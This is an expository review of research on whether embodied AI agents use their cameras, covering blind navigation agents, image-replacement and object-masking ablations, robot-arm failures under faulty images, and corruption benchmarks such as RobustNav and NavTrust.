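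The remaining 13 points are still good evidence that the memory holds useful information about the building. The second agent gained mostly by skipping the first agent's loops. In a sample of 216 episodes, 62% of the first agent's paths contained at least one loop, and the average loop took about 100 steps. The second agent also cut corners through places the first had not visited, though it stayed close to the original path, 32 centimetres away on average in the measured episodes. It did equally well when asked to go from the goal back to the start.

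Wijmans and colleagues also trained a separate network to draw a floor plan from the agent's memory, covering the area within 2.5 metres of the agent's path. They scored each plan by dividing the area it shared with the real plan by the total area covered by the two together. The average score was 32.5% with the trained agent's memory and 12.5% with an untrained network's. The drawing network had learned what buildings usually look like, for example that a wall often has another wall parallel to it. The researchers therefore say the memory is necessary for these plans but not sufficient.

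They conclude that agents can learn to build maps just by learning to navigate, and that this may help explain how sighted agents without a built-in map do so well. The evidence for sighted agents is weaker. When they repeated the floor-plan test on an agent with a depth camera, its memory gave better floor plans than an untrained network's by one measure and worse by another. They suggest that an agent that can see the walls may need to remember them less. Blind and sighted agents may therefore reach the same success rate in different ways, so a blind agent's high score doesn't show that a sighted agent ignores its camera.

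They also claim that the memories of a blind agent are "as valuable as having vision", because the second agent's SPL of 0.85 is about the same as that of the best sighted agents. This comparison isn't fair, because the second agent had the benefit of an earlier trip through the building, while the sighted agents were seeing it for the first time.

### Why SPL shows what the success rate hides

A sighted agent can look into a room and see that it has no other exit, while a blind agent has to go in and feel its way around. The detour makes the blind agent's path longer, but with plenty of time it can still reach the goal. So if a blind agent explores by trial and error, we should expect high success with low path efficiency, as Wijmans and colleagues found.

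Dividing SPL by the success rate gives the average efficiency of the successful episodes, because failed episodes count as zero in both. This is about 0.66 (0.63/0.95) for the blind agents and about 0.88 (0.83/0.94) for the agent with the depth camera. When the shortest path is 10 metres, an efficiency of 0.66 means walking about 15 metres, and 0.88 means a little over 11.

The difference between blind and sighted agents grows with distance. In *DD-PPO* (2019), which introduced the training method that Wijmans and colleagues later used, a blind agent did well on short routes because these mostly require turning towards the goal and walking straight. On routes of 20 to 25 metres, its SPL was 0.3, compared with 0.95 for the sighted agent. Most of the test routes were between 2 and 12 metres long, so an average over all of them understates how much vision matters on long routes.

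Under a strict time limit, this inefficiency causes some episodes to fail. In *Habitat*, where agents had 500 steps per episode, the blind agent succeeded in 62% of episodes in buildings from the Gibson collection, against 89% for an agent with a depth camera. When the time limit is strict, the success rate is therefore a better sign of whether an agent uses vision.

Efficiency can also be misleading without the success rate. The hand-written program that heads straight for the goal had a success rate of 23% and an SPL of 0.23 in the Gibson buildings, so its successful paths were almost perfectly efficient. But it uses no images and succeeds only when nothing is in the way. A better agent may look less efficient because it completes harder routes that a worse agent fails.

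A low SPL on its own also doesn't mean that an agent isn't using its camera. Even a sighted agent will sometimes take a wrong turn in a new building. The shortest path is an even harsher standard when the agent has to search for an object. *StopWatch* (2026) therefore reports a second version of SPL, which compares the agent with an expert program that also has to explore. Comparing the SPL of blind and sighted agents on the same routes is more informative than measuring how far either is from 1.

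### A camera doesn't always help

*Habitat* compared blind and sighted agents using the same training method, number of training steps and test episodes. In Gibson buildings, an agent with a colour camera did only slightly better than the blind one, succeeding in 64% of episodes against 62%. Its SPL was 0.46 against 0.42, a difference smaller than the variation between the colour agent's training runs. Adding colour to depth input lowered SPL from 0.79 to 0.70.

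The researchers suspect that these agents learned details of appearance that didn't carry over to new buildings, as instruction-following agents did. A depth camera shows where the free space is, which is most of the information a point-goal agent needs.

The colour agent in *Habitat* nearly tied with the blind agent because of how it was trained, not because colour images contain little useful information. With 2.5 billion steps of training and more varied buildings, the colour agent in *DD-PPO* succeeded in 99.1% of episodes, with an SPL of 0.93.

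A camera can even make a hand-built system worse. In *Benchmarking Classic and Learned Navigation in Complex 3D Environments* (2019), a conventional robotics program that knew only the direction and distance of the goal reached an SPL of 40–50%, while the version with colour images did much worse. The researchers note that they could have made it ignore the images and match the blind program, but they would have learned nothing new. Adding depth fixed the problem by letting the program locate itself reliably.

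### Losing the position sensor

The blind agents above have a sensor that always gives their exact position. Real robots usually don't have such a sensor indoors, and without one, they need their cameras to work out how far they have moved.

*Modality-invariant Visual Odometry for Embodied Vision* (2023) tested how much images help an agent estimate its own movements. The agent has no position sensor and relies on a separate model for these estimates. When that model received no input, the agent succeeded in 0% of episodes. When the model received only the action the agent had taken, success rose to 13.3%. The agent then made good progress towards the goal, but its movements were noisy, so small errors added up and it rarely stopped within the required distance. Either colour or depth images let the model correct for those errors.

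At first, sighted agents also did badly without the sensor. The colour agent in *DD-PPO* reached an SPL of 0.15 after 2.5 billion steps. According to Deitke and colleagues, the winner of the 2020 point-goal competition succeeded in 28% of episodes, but the 2021 winner succeeded in 96%, with an SPL of 0.74. An agent with a perfect position sensor could reach at most 99% success and an SPL of 0.76 under the same conditions, so by 2021 the cameras had almost completely replaced the sensor.

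### Long distances, stairs and pavements

An earlier experiment seems to contradict the success of blind point-goal agents. In *Gibson Env*, Xia, Zamir and colleagues (2018) trained simulated wheeled robots, with and without a camera, to reach a distant, fixed target from random starting positions. After 1,700 episodes (680,000 frames), only the robot with a camera had learned to reach the target. The paper shows reward curves but does not report success rates.

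They describe the sensors inconsistently, saying in one place that the agent has no external position information and in another that the non-visual sensors in every experiment include its position and the target's relative position. If the blind robot had no position sensor, its failure is unsurprising. If it had one, it may have needed more training, since Wijmans and colleagues trained their agents for about 3,000 times as many steps. The experiment shows that the camera made the task much easier to learn, but not that the task is impossible without one.

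Xia and colleagues also trained a four-legged "ant" robot to climb down a flight of stairs. The version with a camera learned more slowly, but it outperformed the blind version by 70% when they slightly moved the start and the target in testing. The blind robot had probably learned movements that suited one exact starting point.

*Navigation Agents for the Visually Impaired* (2019) trained agents to find particular doors along simulated pavements. The agent with images, visible text and GPS succeeded in 74.9% of episodes, and every agent with images averaged above 55%. The agent without images did worse than a random walk. A random walk doesn't need images either, so this agent had not learned the best blind strategy, and its score is a poor estimate of how well the task can be done blind.

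### Looking for an object

Knowing its own position is the main thing that helps a blind agent in point-goal navigation. In object-goal navigation, this doesn't tell the agent where the refrigerator is or whether it has found one. It could explore the whole building by following the walls and still not know when to stop. This probably explains why blind agents did so poorly in the simulated kitchens of Thomason and colleagues.

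Dwivedi, Roig and colleagues (2022), in *What do navigation agents learn about their environment?*, found a related difference inside trained agents. They identified which of the 512 units in each agent's memory were most closely linked to a particular kind of information, then fixed those units at their average values. Fixing 10 units linked to whether the target was visible greatly reduced the object-goal agent's SPL, more than fixing 50 random units did. For the point-goal agent, fixing 50 units linked to which nearby places were reachable made almost no difference, but fixing six units linked to the target's distance, which the agent gets from its position sensor, caused a drastic fall.

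Dwivedi and colleagues conclude that point-goal agents depend less on visual information. That fits the results for blind agents, although this experiment altered the agents' memories instead of their images. Unexpectedly, fixing the object-goal agent's reachability units lowered SPL but raised the success rate, possibly because the agent explored more. A higher success rate therefore doesn't always mean that an agent is using information better.

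### Following instructions without a graph

Krantz and colleagues retrained their instruction-following agent without some of its inputs, in the version of Room-to-Room where agents move freely. The agent, which has no position sensor, succeeded in 20% of episodes in unseen buildings with all its inputs, and in 0% when it had the instruction but neither colour nor depth images. Blind agents had scored between 14% and 41% on the original navigation graph.

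The blind agent's paths averaged 4.7 metres, compared with 7.7 metres for the full agent. Krantz and colleagues found that agents without depth input struggled to move through a building without collisions. Earlier agents avoided this problem because they moved along the graph.

Vision was clearly necessary here, but the agent may have needed it only to avoid obstacles. It succeeded in 17% of episodes with depth images but no colour, and in the same share with both kinds of image but no instruction. Most of its score therefore came from moving around successfully and learning typical routes, not from matching the instruction to what it saw.

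The agent with colour but no depth succeeded in only 4% of episodes, about the same as choosing actions at random (3%). This comparison overstates the importance of a depth camera. The network that processed the depth images had been trained on point-goal navigation, while the one that processed colour images had been trained to classify photographs. So when Krantz and colleagues removed depth, they also removed what the depth network had learned about navigation.

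Newer agents can get the same information from colour images. In *End-to-End Navigation with Vision Language Models* (2024), an agent succeeded in 50.4% of episodes with a depth sensor and 47.2% when it used colour images to identify the floor instead. *LG-VLN* follows instructions with one colour camera and no depth sensor. It compares its expected movement with the movement estimated from the images, which helps it detect when it is stuck. The blind point-goal agents detect collisions in much the same way, but use a position sensor instead of a camera.

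An agent needs colour when the task depends on something with no three-dimensional shape. In *GaussGym* (2025), robots had to cross an obstacle field with a yellow patch on the floor that carried a penalty. The robot with a colour camera went around the patch, while the one with only depth sensing walked straight through it.

### Comparing the results

Several of the results above come from comparisons in which the blind and sighted agents had the same training and tests and differed only in whether they received images. The highest blind score does not come from such a comparison.

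The most recent result in the table comes from *SimWorld Studio*, which tested agents built on Qwen3.5-27B. The paper calls the task object-goal navigation, but it is closer to point-goal navigation because even the blind agent has the goal's location. In unseen scenes, the blind agent succeeded in 50% of episodes and the agent with colour images in 83%. However, the spread of the reported scores is what we would expect from only six episodes, so the difference would be just two episodes. The table gives the results from the larger set of seen scenes.

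| Task | Blind agent's remaining inputs | Blind | Sighted | Like for like? | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point-goal, Gibson buildings | Position, heading, goal | 62% (0.42) | Colour: 64% (0.46); depth: 89% (0.79) | Yes | *Habitat*, 2019 |
| Point-goal, Matterport3D buildings | Position, heading, goal | 35% (0.25) | Colour: 42% (0.30); depth: 69% (0.54) | Yes | *Habitat*, 2019 |
| Point-goal, routes of 20–25 m | Position, heading, goal | SPL 0.3 | SPL 0.95 | Same routes; training may differ | *DD-PPO*, 2019 |
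| Point-goal, Matterport3D buildings | Position, heading, goal, signal near goal | 95.1% (0.63) | Depth: 94.0% (0.83) | No, different training buildings | Wijmans and colleagues, 2023 |
| Distant fixed target | Unclear whether position was included | Did not learn the task | Learned the task | Unclear, no success rates | Xia and colleagues, 2018 |
| Approaching a named object, unseen kitchens | Text, previous action, permitted moves | 3.5% | 18.1% | Yes | Thomason and colleagues, 2018 |
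| Instruction following, free movement | Instruction, memory of the episode | 0% (0.00) | Colour and depth: 20% (0.18) | Yes | Krantz and colleagues, 2020 |
| Reaching an object at a known distance and direction | Distance and direction of goal | 45.5% | Colour: 63.6% | Probably, but a small test | *SimWorld Studio*, 2026 |

*Success rate, with SPL in brackets where available.*

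## What happens when a trained agent is given the wrong image?

Most of the blind agents described so far trained without images. A test-time ablation instead takes an agent that trained with images and gives it the wrong ones. When the score falls, it is often hard to tell whether the agent lost information it was using or the unfamiliar input disrupted its behavior.

### How a replacement test works

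The researcher runs the trained agent on the same test episodes twice, first with normal images and then with each image replaced before it reaches the agent's vision network. The other inputs stay the same, so the difference between the two scores is the effect of the replacement.

It matters where in the agent the replacement happens. Giving the agent a black image differs from setting its image features to zero, because the vision network still turns a black image into a list of numbers, its features, as it would any other image.

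In navigation, changing one move takes the agent to a different viewpoint, which changes everything it observes afterward. One wrong turn can therefore ruin an episode, though an agent may also recover from several. Some models also respond differently when given the same image twice, which limits how small an effect a test can detect.

| Replacement | What it removes | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
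| Black image | Everything about the scene | The other input channels |
| Random noise | Everything about the scene | The other channels, plus meaningless fine detail |
| Image from another place | Everything specific to this place | What most rooms have in common, plus false information about this one |
| Masked object | The appearance of one object | The rest of the scene, and often a patch where the object was |
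| Mirrored view | Which things are on the left and which on the right | The objects themselves, their colours and their distances |
| Frozen frame | Everything that has changed since the frame | A correct view of an earlier moment |

### Answering questions from the wrong images

Ilinykh, Emampoor and Dobnik (2022), in *Look and Answer the Question*, ran three of these replacements on a model for embodied question answering in Matterport3D buildings. They tested only the part that answers the question, not the part that navigates. The answering part receives the question and the last five frames of the route, then picks one of 35 answers. About 85% of the questions ask for an object's colour, and the rest ask which room the object is in.

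The researchers produced wrong images by moving questions between episodes, so a question about a stove might come with frames of a bedroom. They also trained one model on black images and another on questions alone.

| Images in training | Images in testing | Accuracy | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | 0.380 | −0.005 |
| Correct | From another episode | 0.266 | 0.013 |
| Correct | Black | 0.246 | 0.004 |
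| Correct | Random noise | 0.211 | −0.005 |
| Black | Black | 0.323 | 0.014 |
| None | None | 0.362 | 0.024 |

*Results from Ilinykh and colleagues. Kappa measures how far a model's accuracy exceeds chance.*

The model trained on questions alone had an accuracy of 0.362, less than two percentage points below the model with correct images. But the model trained with images lost 11 points when it was given the wrong ones. These results are compatible because a model trained with images may come to depend on them even if the questions alone contain enough clues to reach nearly the same accuracy. The biggest losses were on questions about an object's colour that don't name its room, where accuracy fell from 0.528 to 0.307 with images from another episode.

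Accuracy on questions about rooms stayed at 0.222 with images from elsewhere and with black images. This is weak evidence about whether the agent uses its images, because the test set has only 15 distinct question-answer pairs about rooms, and seven of them also appear in training.

Ilinykh and colleagues note that the model did better with images from elsewhere, or with black images, than with noise. They conclude that it had learned some general visual patterns but could not reason about the details of a scene. This explanation is plausible for images from elsewhere, since homes tend to contain similar things in similar colours. It doesn't explain why the model did better with black images than with noise, because neither contains any information about a home. The model also scored higher the more closely the replacement images resembled the training images, so it may simply perform worse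 on less familiar input.

The kappa scores are harder to interpret. Cohen's kappa compares a model's accuracy with the accuracy it would have if someone shuffled its answers at random among the questions:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the actual accuracy and p_e is the expected accuracy after shuffling. A kappa of 1 means every answer is right, and 0 means shuffling would make no difference. All six scores are close to 0. Ilinykh and colleagues take this to mean that even the model with correct images does no better than one that has memorised how common each answer is.

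If so, the drop from 0.380 to 0.266 can't be a loss of knowledge about particular objects, because the model had no such knowledge. But the kappa scores don't fit well with the accuracies. Shuffling would give room names to some colour questions and colours to some room questions, so any model that can tell them apart should lose accuracy. At the accuracies reported for correct images, a model that could tell them apart but otherwise guessed would have a kappa of about 0.1. The near-zero scores may therefore contain an error, and the accuracies are better evidence.

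### Hiding the objects that an instruction names

Replacing a whole image can't show which part of it mattered. In *Diagnosing Vision-and-Language Navigation*, Zhu, Qi and colleagues (2021) altered particular parts of the images and instructions given to trained agents. They studied nine agents but ran the image tests only on the six indoor ones, because the outdoor street views have no labels showing where the objects are. Four follow instructions from Room-to-Room (R2R). The other two follow instructions from Room-across-Room (RxR), which uses the same buildings but has longer, more winding routes and longer instructions, averaging 111 words compared with 29 in R2R.

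The researchers hid each object by filling the box around it with the average colour of its surroundings. In one test, they hid every object the instruction mentioned. If an agent steers by the couch it has been told to pass, hiding the couch should make it more likely to get lost.

Hiding the objects named in an instruction could lower the agent's score even if it had never connected the word "couch" with the couch. The flat patches of colour used to hide objects make an image look strange, and any large object can help an agent recognise a living room. Zhu and colleagues therefore hid the same number of randomly chosen objects as a control. Only the extra drop in score from hiding the named objects is evidence that the agent was looking for them.

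| Agent | Normal success | Named objects hidden | Random objects hidden | Object words masked | Random words masked | All objects hidden | Views mirrored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EnvDrop (R2R) | 49.8% | −10% | −8% | −36% | −31% | −34% | −41% |
| FAST (R2R) | 63.9% | −24% | −19% | −38% | −26% | −67% | −30% |
| VLN↻BERT (R2R) | 53.3% | −5% | −3% | −21% | −8% | −37% | −48% |
| PREVALENT (R2R) | 57.1% | −13% | −11% | −20% | −8% | −47% | −59% |
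| CLIP-ViL (RxR) | 40.2% | −19% | −16% | −48% | −35% | −30% | −36% |
| HAMT (RxR) | 52.5% | −23% | −20% | −32% | −23% | −43% | −47% |

*Success rate in unseen buildings, and its relative change in each test, from Zhu and colleagues. A change of −10% takes EnvDrop from 49.8% to about 45%.*

FAST lost 24% of its successes when the objects named in the instruction disappeared and 19% when random objects disappeared, so only 5 points of the loss are evidence that it uses the named landmarks. For the other agents, the difference is 2 or 3 points. For EnvDrop, this is about one percentage point of success rate, roughly the sampling error of a single score on R2R. But all six agents lost more when the named objects disappeared, so the effect is probably real, though small.

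The control may also make the effect look smaller than it is. In RxR, the average panorama shows about 36 objects, and the instruction mentions about 12 of them. If the random choice can include any visible object, it will hide about a third of the mentioned objects. In R2R the share is about 15%. The control matches the number of objects but not their size, and hiding a bed removes much more of the image than hiding a vase.

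Zhu and colleagues were surprised that their R2R agents still succeeded in more than 44% of episodes when the objects named in the instructions were hidden, and they doubt that the agents reliably match words to objects. Their doubt is reasonable, but the agents could still use the shape of the room, the headings and the remaining objects.

### Masking words has a larger effect

Every agent's performance dropped more when Zhu and colleagues masked the object words in the instruction than when they hid the objects themselves. EnvDrop's performance, for example, dropped 36% with the words masked and 10% with the objects hidden. The researchers conclude that the agents' attention to text and images is unbalanced.

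These figures exaggerate the imbalance, however. Masking random words also does a lot of damage. Once we subtract that, the loss from masking object words is 5 to 13 points, and the corresponding loss from hiding named objects is 2 to 5. The researchers also counted every noun as an object word, so masking removed words such as "hallway" and "room", which help an agent follow a route but aren't objects that a patch can cover. The text probably did matter more to these agents, but not three or four times as much.

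By contrast, masking object words reduced the share of routes the outdoor agents completed by less than masking random words did, while masking direction words such as "left" and "stop" reduced it by 45% to 90%. This fits Schumann and Riezler's finding that their outdoor agents made little use of landmarks.

### Mirrored rooms and distant objects

Zhu and colleagues also mirrored the images at randomly selected viewpoints, without changing the agents' other inputs. A doorway on the agent's left then appears on its right, but the agent must still go left to go through it. Mirroring reduced success by 30% to 59%. For every agent except FAST, it reduced success more than hiding all the objects in every view did.

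A mirrored living room still looks like a living room, so unfamiliar images are a less likely explanation for the drop in performance here than with black images or noise. The agents clearly used the images to tell which direction things were in. FAST may have lost less because it can return to an earlier viewpoint after a wrong turn. But the test doesn't show what the agents were looking for. An agent that uses images only to find openings in walls would also go the wrong way when the openings appear on the wrong side.

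The agents also used more than their immediate surroundings. Hiding the three or four objects within 3 metres reduced success by 1% to 8%, while hiding the same number of objects at any distance reduced it by 3% to 10%.

These results suggest that the agents relied much more on the layout and general appearance of a scene than on the particular objects in their instructions.

### Changing the instruction and leaving the image alone

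An experimenter can avoid strange images by keeping the normal ones and changing what the agent should do. In *Behavioral Analysis of Vision-and-Language Navigation Agents*, Yang, Majumdar and Lee (2023) took routes from RxR and shortened each route and its instruction. They moved the agent along the shortened route and recorded the probability it gave each possible next action. They then repeated this with one sentence added to the instruction, such as "Walk towards the bathroom", and measured how the probabilities changed.

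This measures one decision at a time. Yang and colleagues point out that success over a whole episode can be misleading, because one mistake can lead to others and make a masked word seem more important than it was.

They first tested HAMT, one of the agents that Zhu and colleagues had studied. It responded strongly to directions. Telling it to turn left and walk forward increased the probability of a move to the left by 0.38, and telling it to turn right increased the probability of a move to the right by 0.44. It was also good at stopping. The probability of stopping was 0.36 higher when the instruction ended at the agent's current position than when it continued for another step.

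The agent was much worse at walking towards objects. The researchers used 839 cases in which a suitable object was within 3 metres and at least one permitted move led almost straight towards it. The added sentence increased the probability of such a move by only 0.07. Part of this increase may not come from recognising the object, because the agent also became more likely to move in general. It stopped 65% of the time without the added sentence and 37% of the time with it.

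Naming a room also had a weak effect. Even when a room of the right kind was one move away, the agent on average moved slightly away from it, though less than it did without the sentence naming the room.

| Skill | EnvDrop | CLIP-ViL | HAMT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping | 62.7 | 66.8 | 71.7 |
| Turning | 27.1 | 27.5 | 43.7 |
| Walking towards an object | 11.1 | 12.8 | 12.0 |
| Walking towards a room | 23.6 | 26.8 | 26.6 |

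*Average probability given to correct actions, in per cent, from Yang and colleagues.*

Viewpoints in these buildings have four neighbours on average, so an agent that chose evenly between stopping and moving to each neighbour would give each option a probability of 20%. All three agents gave less than 20% to the moves that led towards the object.

Zhu and colleagues measured success rates on RxR of 35.3% for EnvDrop, 40.2% for CLIP-ViL and 52.5% for HAMT. Despite its higher success rate, HAMT is hardly better than EnvDrop at walking towards a named object. Its largest improvement is in turning, which an agent can do from the headings of its permitted moves without using an image.

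Some of the weakness may come from the test itself. The most common objects were chairs and tables, and a room can contain several of either, so "Walk towards the chair" can have more than one reasonable answer. People who write RxR instructions usually describe an object in more detail.

These agents all date from 2019 to 2021, so the results are weak evidence about newer ones, such as the four that Makowski and colleagues tested.

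### Did the agent lose information, or was it confused?

An agent that makes no use of normal images might still do worse with black or noisy ones. Its network combines image features with its other inputs, and it was trained only on the features of ordinary images. Unfamiliar features can disrupt this combination and lead the agent to choose the wrong action, even when the instruction alone was enough to choose the right one.

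Accuracy fell by about 13 points when Ilinykh and colleagues gave black images to a model trained on correct ones. A model that had also trained on black images scored 0.323, only about 6 points below the original. The black images contain equally little information in both cases, so the results suggest that more than half of the drop depends on what the model had trained on.

Stronger evidence comes from manipulation, where a robot arm picks up and moves objects. *Blackout vs. Freeze* (Suh, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested two current vision-language-action models, π0.5 and GR00T, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. The robot has one camera viewing the whole scene and another on its wrist. With normal images, π0.5 succeeded in about 95% of simulated tasks.

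Blacking out the scene camera reduced π0.5's success rate to about 22%. A version trained with a black frame in place of a camera image in 20% of samples succeeded in 94.7% of tasks with the scene camera blacked out. The robot could therefore do almost as well without that camera after training with black images, so the first result alone would have wrongly suggested that the camera was essential.

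Even without retraining, replacing the features of the black image with the average features of normal training images raised success from 22.7% to 64.7%. The average contains no information about the current scene, although it may reflect what the training scenes have in common. The same replacement made GR00T perform worse under blackout, so it doesn't help every model. The wrist camera kept working in all of these tests, but a navigation agent with a single camera would have no second view to use.

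Researchers have several ways of dealing with this problem, though none of them removes it completely.

Experimenters can replace the correct image with a realistic substitute, such as a photograph of another room. The agent is then given familiar kinds of images, but their combination with the question may be unfamiliar, because training rarely pairs a question about a stove with five views of a bedroom. Because the substitute is misleading, a lower score shows that the image affected the agent's choices, but not how much the correct image had helped. For example, a model that correctly identifies a brown sofa in the wrong photograph may score lower because it used the image.

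Matched controls, such as the random objects used by Zhu and colleagues, let researchers subtract the damage that any change of the same kind would cause. The correction is only as good as the match. Such a control can show that the named objects are no more important than others, but not how much the agent needs objects in general. No comparable control exists for hiding all the objects at once, which covers each panorama with about 35 patches.

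Retraining on the altered images makes them familiar, but it produces a different agent. The model that Ilinykh and colleagues trained on black images had to learn as much as it could from patterns in the questions. The original model could also use images, so it may have learned those patterns less thoroughly. Retraining may therefore have recovered some accuracy that the original model got from its images. The robot that trained with black frames had likewise learned to extract more information from its other camera.

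The objection is much weaker when an agent's score stays the same. If an agent does as well with black images as with normal ones, confusion has not lowered its score, and it didn't need the images to get that score. When the score falls, the evidence that the agent relies on its images is strongest if a realistic substitute also lowers the score and retraining recovers little of the loss. The question-answering model meets only the first condition, since images from elsewhere lowered its score by 11 points but a model with no images nearly matched it.

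### What robot arms do when the image is wrong

The robot-arm studies also recorded how the robots moved, which success rates don't measure. Suh and colleagues compared a black image from the wrist camera with a frozen one, which repeats the frame from the start of the fault. Without sensors reporting its arm's position, GR00T succeeded in 0% of tasks with either fault. But at least one joint exceeded its speed limit in 18% of episodes with the black image and 90% with the frozen one. Contact forces above 100 newtons lasted for several steps in 33% of episodes with the frozen image and in none with the black one.

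The frozen image is an ordinary picture from an earlier moment, and for the first 20 steps the robot's commands were almost the same as with a working camera. By steps 50 to 79 they bore almost no relation to the normal commands, because the arm had moved while the image stayed the same. The black image could change the robot's movements immediately. The success rate alone does not show this difference in timing.

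Some robots also reach for objects that are no longer there. In *LIBERO-PRO*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) asked a model to pick up a bottle of salad dressing and put it in a basket. When they removed the bottle, the arm still moved to the bottle's usual place and closed its gripper on air. When they put a can of alphabet soup there instead, the arm picked up the soup. They describe these as examples and don't report how often they happened.

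The standard version of this benchmark, LIBERO, makes the behaviour easy to learn because its test tasks differ from its training tasks only in tiny changes to where the objects start. A robot can therefore succeed by repeating a memorised movement. As Zhou and colleagues moved the target further from its usual place, success fell to zero for all three models they tested, though π0.5 tolerated about twice the displacement of the other two.

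These robots do use visual information about their target. In *VLA-Trace*, Shi, Ren and colleagues (2026) replaced the target object with background in the image but left the real object in place. Average success fell by 76 percentage points for π0.5 and by 48 for OpenVLA, which was also among the models in *LIBERO-PRO*. Suh and colleagues found that making objects invisible to the wrist camera alone reduced success from about 95% to less than 3%, even though the other camera still showed them. A robot may well start a memorised reach without checking that the object is there, but still need to see the object to grasp it.

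## Do failures on degraded images show that current agents rely on vision?

A robot is far more likely to have a dirty lens, shake, or enter a dark corridor than to receive a photograph of another building. Corruption benchmarks simulate these conditions and measure how much of the agent's success rate remains.

Current agents often perform much worse on degraded images, so their actions clearly depend on the images in some way. But the drop in performance doesn't show that the agents were using the right parts of the image. An agent that performs almost as well on degraded images is even harder to interpret, because it may see well despite the damage or hardly use its camera.

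### How a corruption benchmark works

Researchers take an agent trained on clean images and degrade the images it receives during testing. Typical corruptions are blur, darkness, sensor noise and dirt on the lens. These make a doorway on the left harder to see but don't move it, so the correct action stays the same.

A severity setting controls the strength of the damage, often on a scale from 1 to 5 or from 0 to 1. The researcher then divides the agent's score under each corruption by its clean score and averages the results:

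retention = (1/K) Σ m_k / m_0

Here m_0 is the score on clean images, m_k is the score under corruption k, and K is the number of corruptions. An agent that succeeds in 60% of episodes with clean images, 48% with blur and 30% with noise retains 0.8 of its score under blur and 0.5 under noise, an average of 0.65.

### RobustNav, the first framework for navigation

*RobustNav* (Chattopadhyay, Hoffman and colleagues, 2021) tested point-goal and object-goal agents in 15 simulated apartments not used in training. The tests included seven image corruptions and several faults in the robot's movements. Only the point-goal agents had a position sensor. Each kind of agent had one version with a colour camera and another with colour and depth cameras. The corruptions were applied only to the colour images.

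| Colour image | Point-goal, colour | Point-goal, colour and depth | Object-goal, colour | Object-goal, colour and depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 98.8 | 98.5 | 31.1 | 35.6 |
| Low light | 94.4 | 99.5 | 10.8 | 21.6 |
| Motion blur | 95.7 | 99.4 | 10.6 | 20.3 |
| Cracked lens | 82.1 | 95.7 | 7.2 | 24.3 |
| Out of focus | 75.9 | 99.1 | 5.0 | 19.2 |
| Speckle noise | 67.4 | 98.7 | 9.0 | 18.6 |
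| Narrower field of view | 42.5 | 89.1 | 9.8 | 9.9 |
| Spatter on the lens | 33.6 | 98.9 | 6.8 | 21.1 |

*Success rate, in per cent, from Chattopadhyay and colleagues. Corruptions with adjustable severity are at the highest level.*

Spatter reduced the colour-only point-goal agent's success from 98.8% to 33.6%, but lost information probably explains only part of the drop. Blind point-goal agents in *Habitat* succeeded 62% of the time in Gibson buildings. The comparison is loose because the buildings and time limits differ, but the spattered images may well have been worse for this agent than no images.

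On a standard photograph-classification test, the agent's vision network was right 19.7% of the time on images with spatter and 9.4% of the time on out-of-focus images. The navigation agent, however, did far better with out-of-focus images than with spatter. This is further evidence that the damage to navigation doesn't depend only on how recognisable the objects remain.

The agent's success recovered to 91.8% after about 166,000 steps of further training on spattered images, compared with 75 million steps in the original training. The extra training took place in the test apartments, so some of the recovery may come from learning their layout. Still, the agent could do the task with spattered images once those images were familiar.

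Adding a depth camera almost removed the point-goal agent's losses. Chattopadhyay and colleagues suggest that the losses are small because agents with depth rely much less on the colour image.

Whether degraded images affect an agent may depend on its other sensors. The researchers also tested Occupancy Anticipation, the map-building agent that won the 2020 point-goal competition. Without sensor noise, the version that used colour and depth succeeded in 92.5% of episodes with clean images and 94.8% with spatter. Under competition conditions, which provided no position sensor, spatter reduced success from 65.9% to 41.6%. Without that sensor, the agent probably needed its colour images to track its own movements. But the two results come from separately trained versions, so the missing sensor may not be the only cause of the difference.

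Object-goal agents also had trouble stopping. The researchers ended each episode automatically as soon as the target was close enough and in view. This raised the colour agent's success rate by 7.1 points with clean images, and by 13.9 points when its images were out of focus and its movements drifted to one side.

### Seven newer agents in NavTrust

In *NavTrust*, Jiang, Chaudhary and colleagues (2026) extended this approach to depth images and written instructions. They tested seven agents, three of which follow instructions. ETPNav builds a map as it moves and receives panoramic colour and depth images, while NaVid and Uni-NaVid are video-based language models with only a colour camera. The other four agents search for objects. WMNav, L3MVN and VLFM use depth, and PSL does not.

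The benchmark has eight colour corruptions, four depth corruptions and five kinds of change to the instruction. On a scale from 0 to 1, the severity of the image corruptions is 0.5 for RxR and the object-goal task and 0.6 for R2R.

On degraded colour images, VLFM retained the largest share of its success rate, 0.94. On RxR, Uni-NaVid retained 0.64 and NaVid 0.62. With random black frames, NaVid lost 22 percentage points, Uni-NaVid 25, PSL 27 and ETPNav 15, while L3MVN lost none. (The paper gives these losses in per cent, but they match its retention scores only if read as percentage points.) As in RobustNav, the agents with a depth camera generally did better.

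Jiang and colleagues credit VLFM's result to its vision-language network, BLIP-2, which they consider robust because it learned from varied real photographs. But adding random noise to the depth images reduced VLFM's success from 50% to 0% and L3MVN's from 50% to 2%. These agents may instead get most of what they need from depth, so damage to the colour image matters less. VLFM presumably needs colour to recognise its target, but the results don't show how much of its success depends on colour.

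Some agents with depth cameras are less vulnerable. The same noise reduced WMNav's success from 55% to 49% and ETPNav's from 56% to 53% on RxR. ETPNav, which uses depth alone to propose places to walk to, fell further, to 37%, when parts of the depth image were missing.

Changes to the instruction also lowered performance substantially. Masking half the words lowered NaVid's score on RxR by 12 points, Uni-NaVid's by 21 and ETPNav's by 28. Masking every word reduced all three to nearly random navigation, so they needed the instruction for most of their success. The test never removes visual input this completely, because its black frames are intermittent and the agent can use what it saw before and after them.

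### What the repairs recovered

Jiang and colleagues tried several ways to help ETPNav handle degraded images, using part of R2R. They trained it on corrupted images, either changing the corruption from frame to frame or keeping it the same for a whole episode. They also used an agent trained this way to teach another, and separately added small correcting networks, called adapters, to the vision system.

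| Repair | Colour corruptions | Depth corruptions |
|---|---|---|
| Corrupted training, new corruption each frame | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| Corrupted training, one corruption per episode | 0.92 | 0.72 |
| The same, with stronger corruption | 0.94 | 0.75 |
| Learning from a robust teacher | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| Adapters | 0.33 | 0.89 |

*Share of clean success retained by ETPNav after each repair, from Jiang and colleagues.*

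The adapters raised retention under depth corruptions from 0.62 to 0.89 but failed badly under colour corruptions, which the researchers attribute to an incompatible colour network. Having a language model rewrite the instructions before the agent received them raised retention by 0.14 for NaVid, 0.20 for Uni-NaVid and 0.32 for ETPNav.

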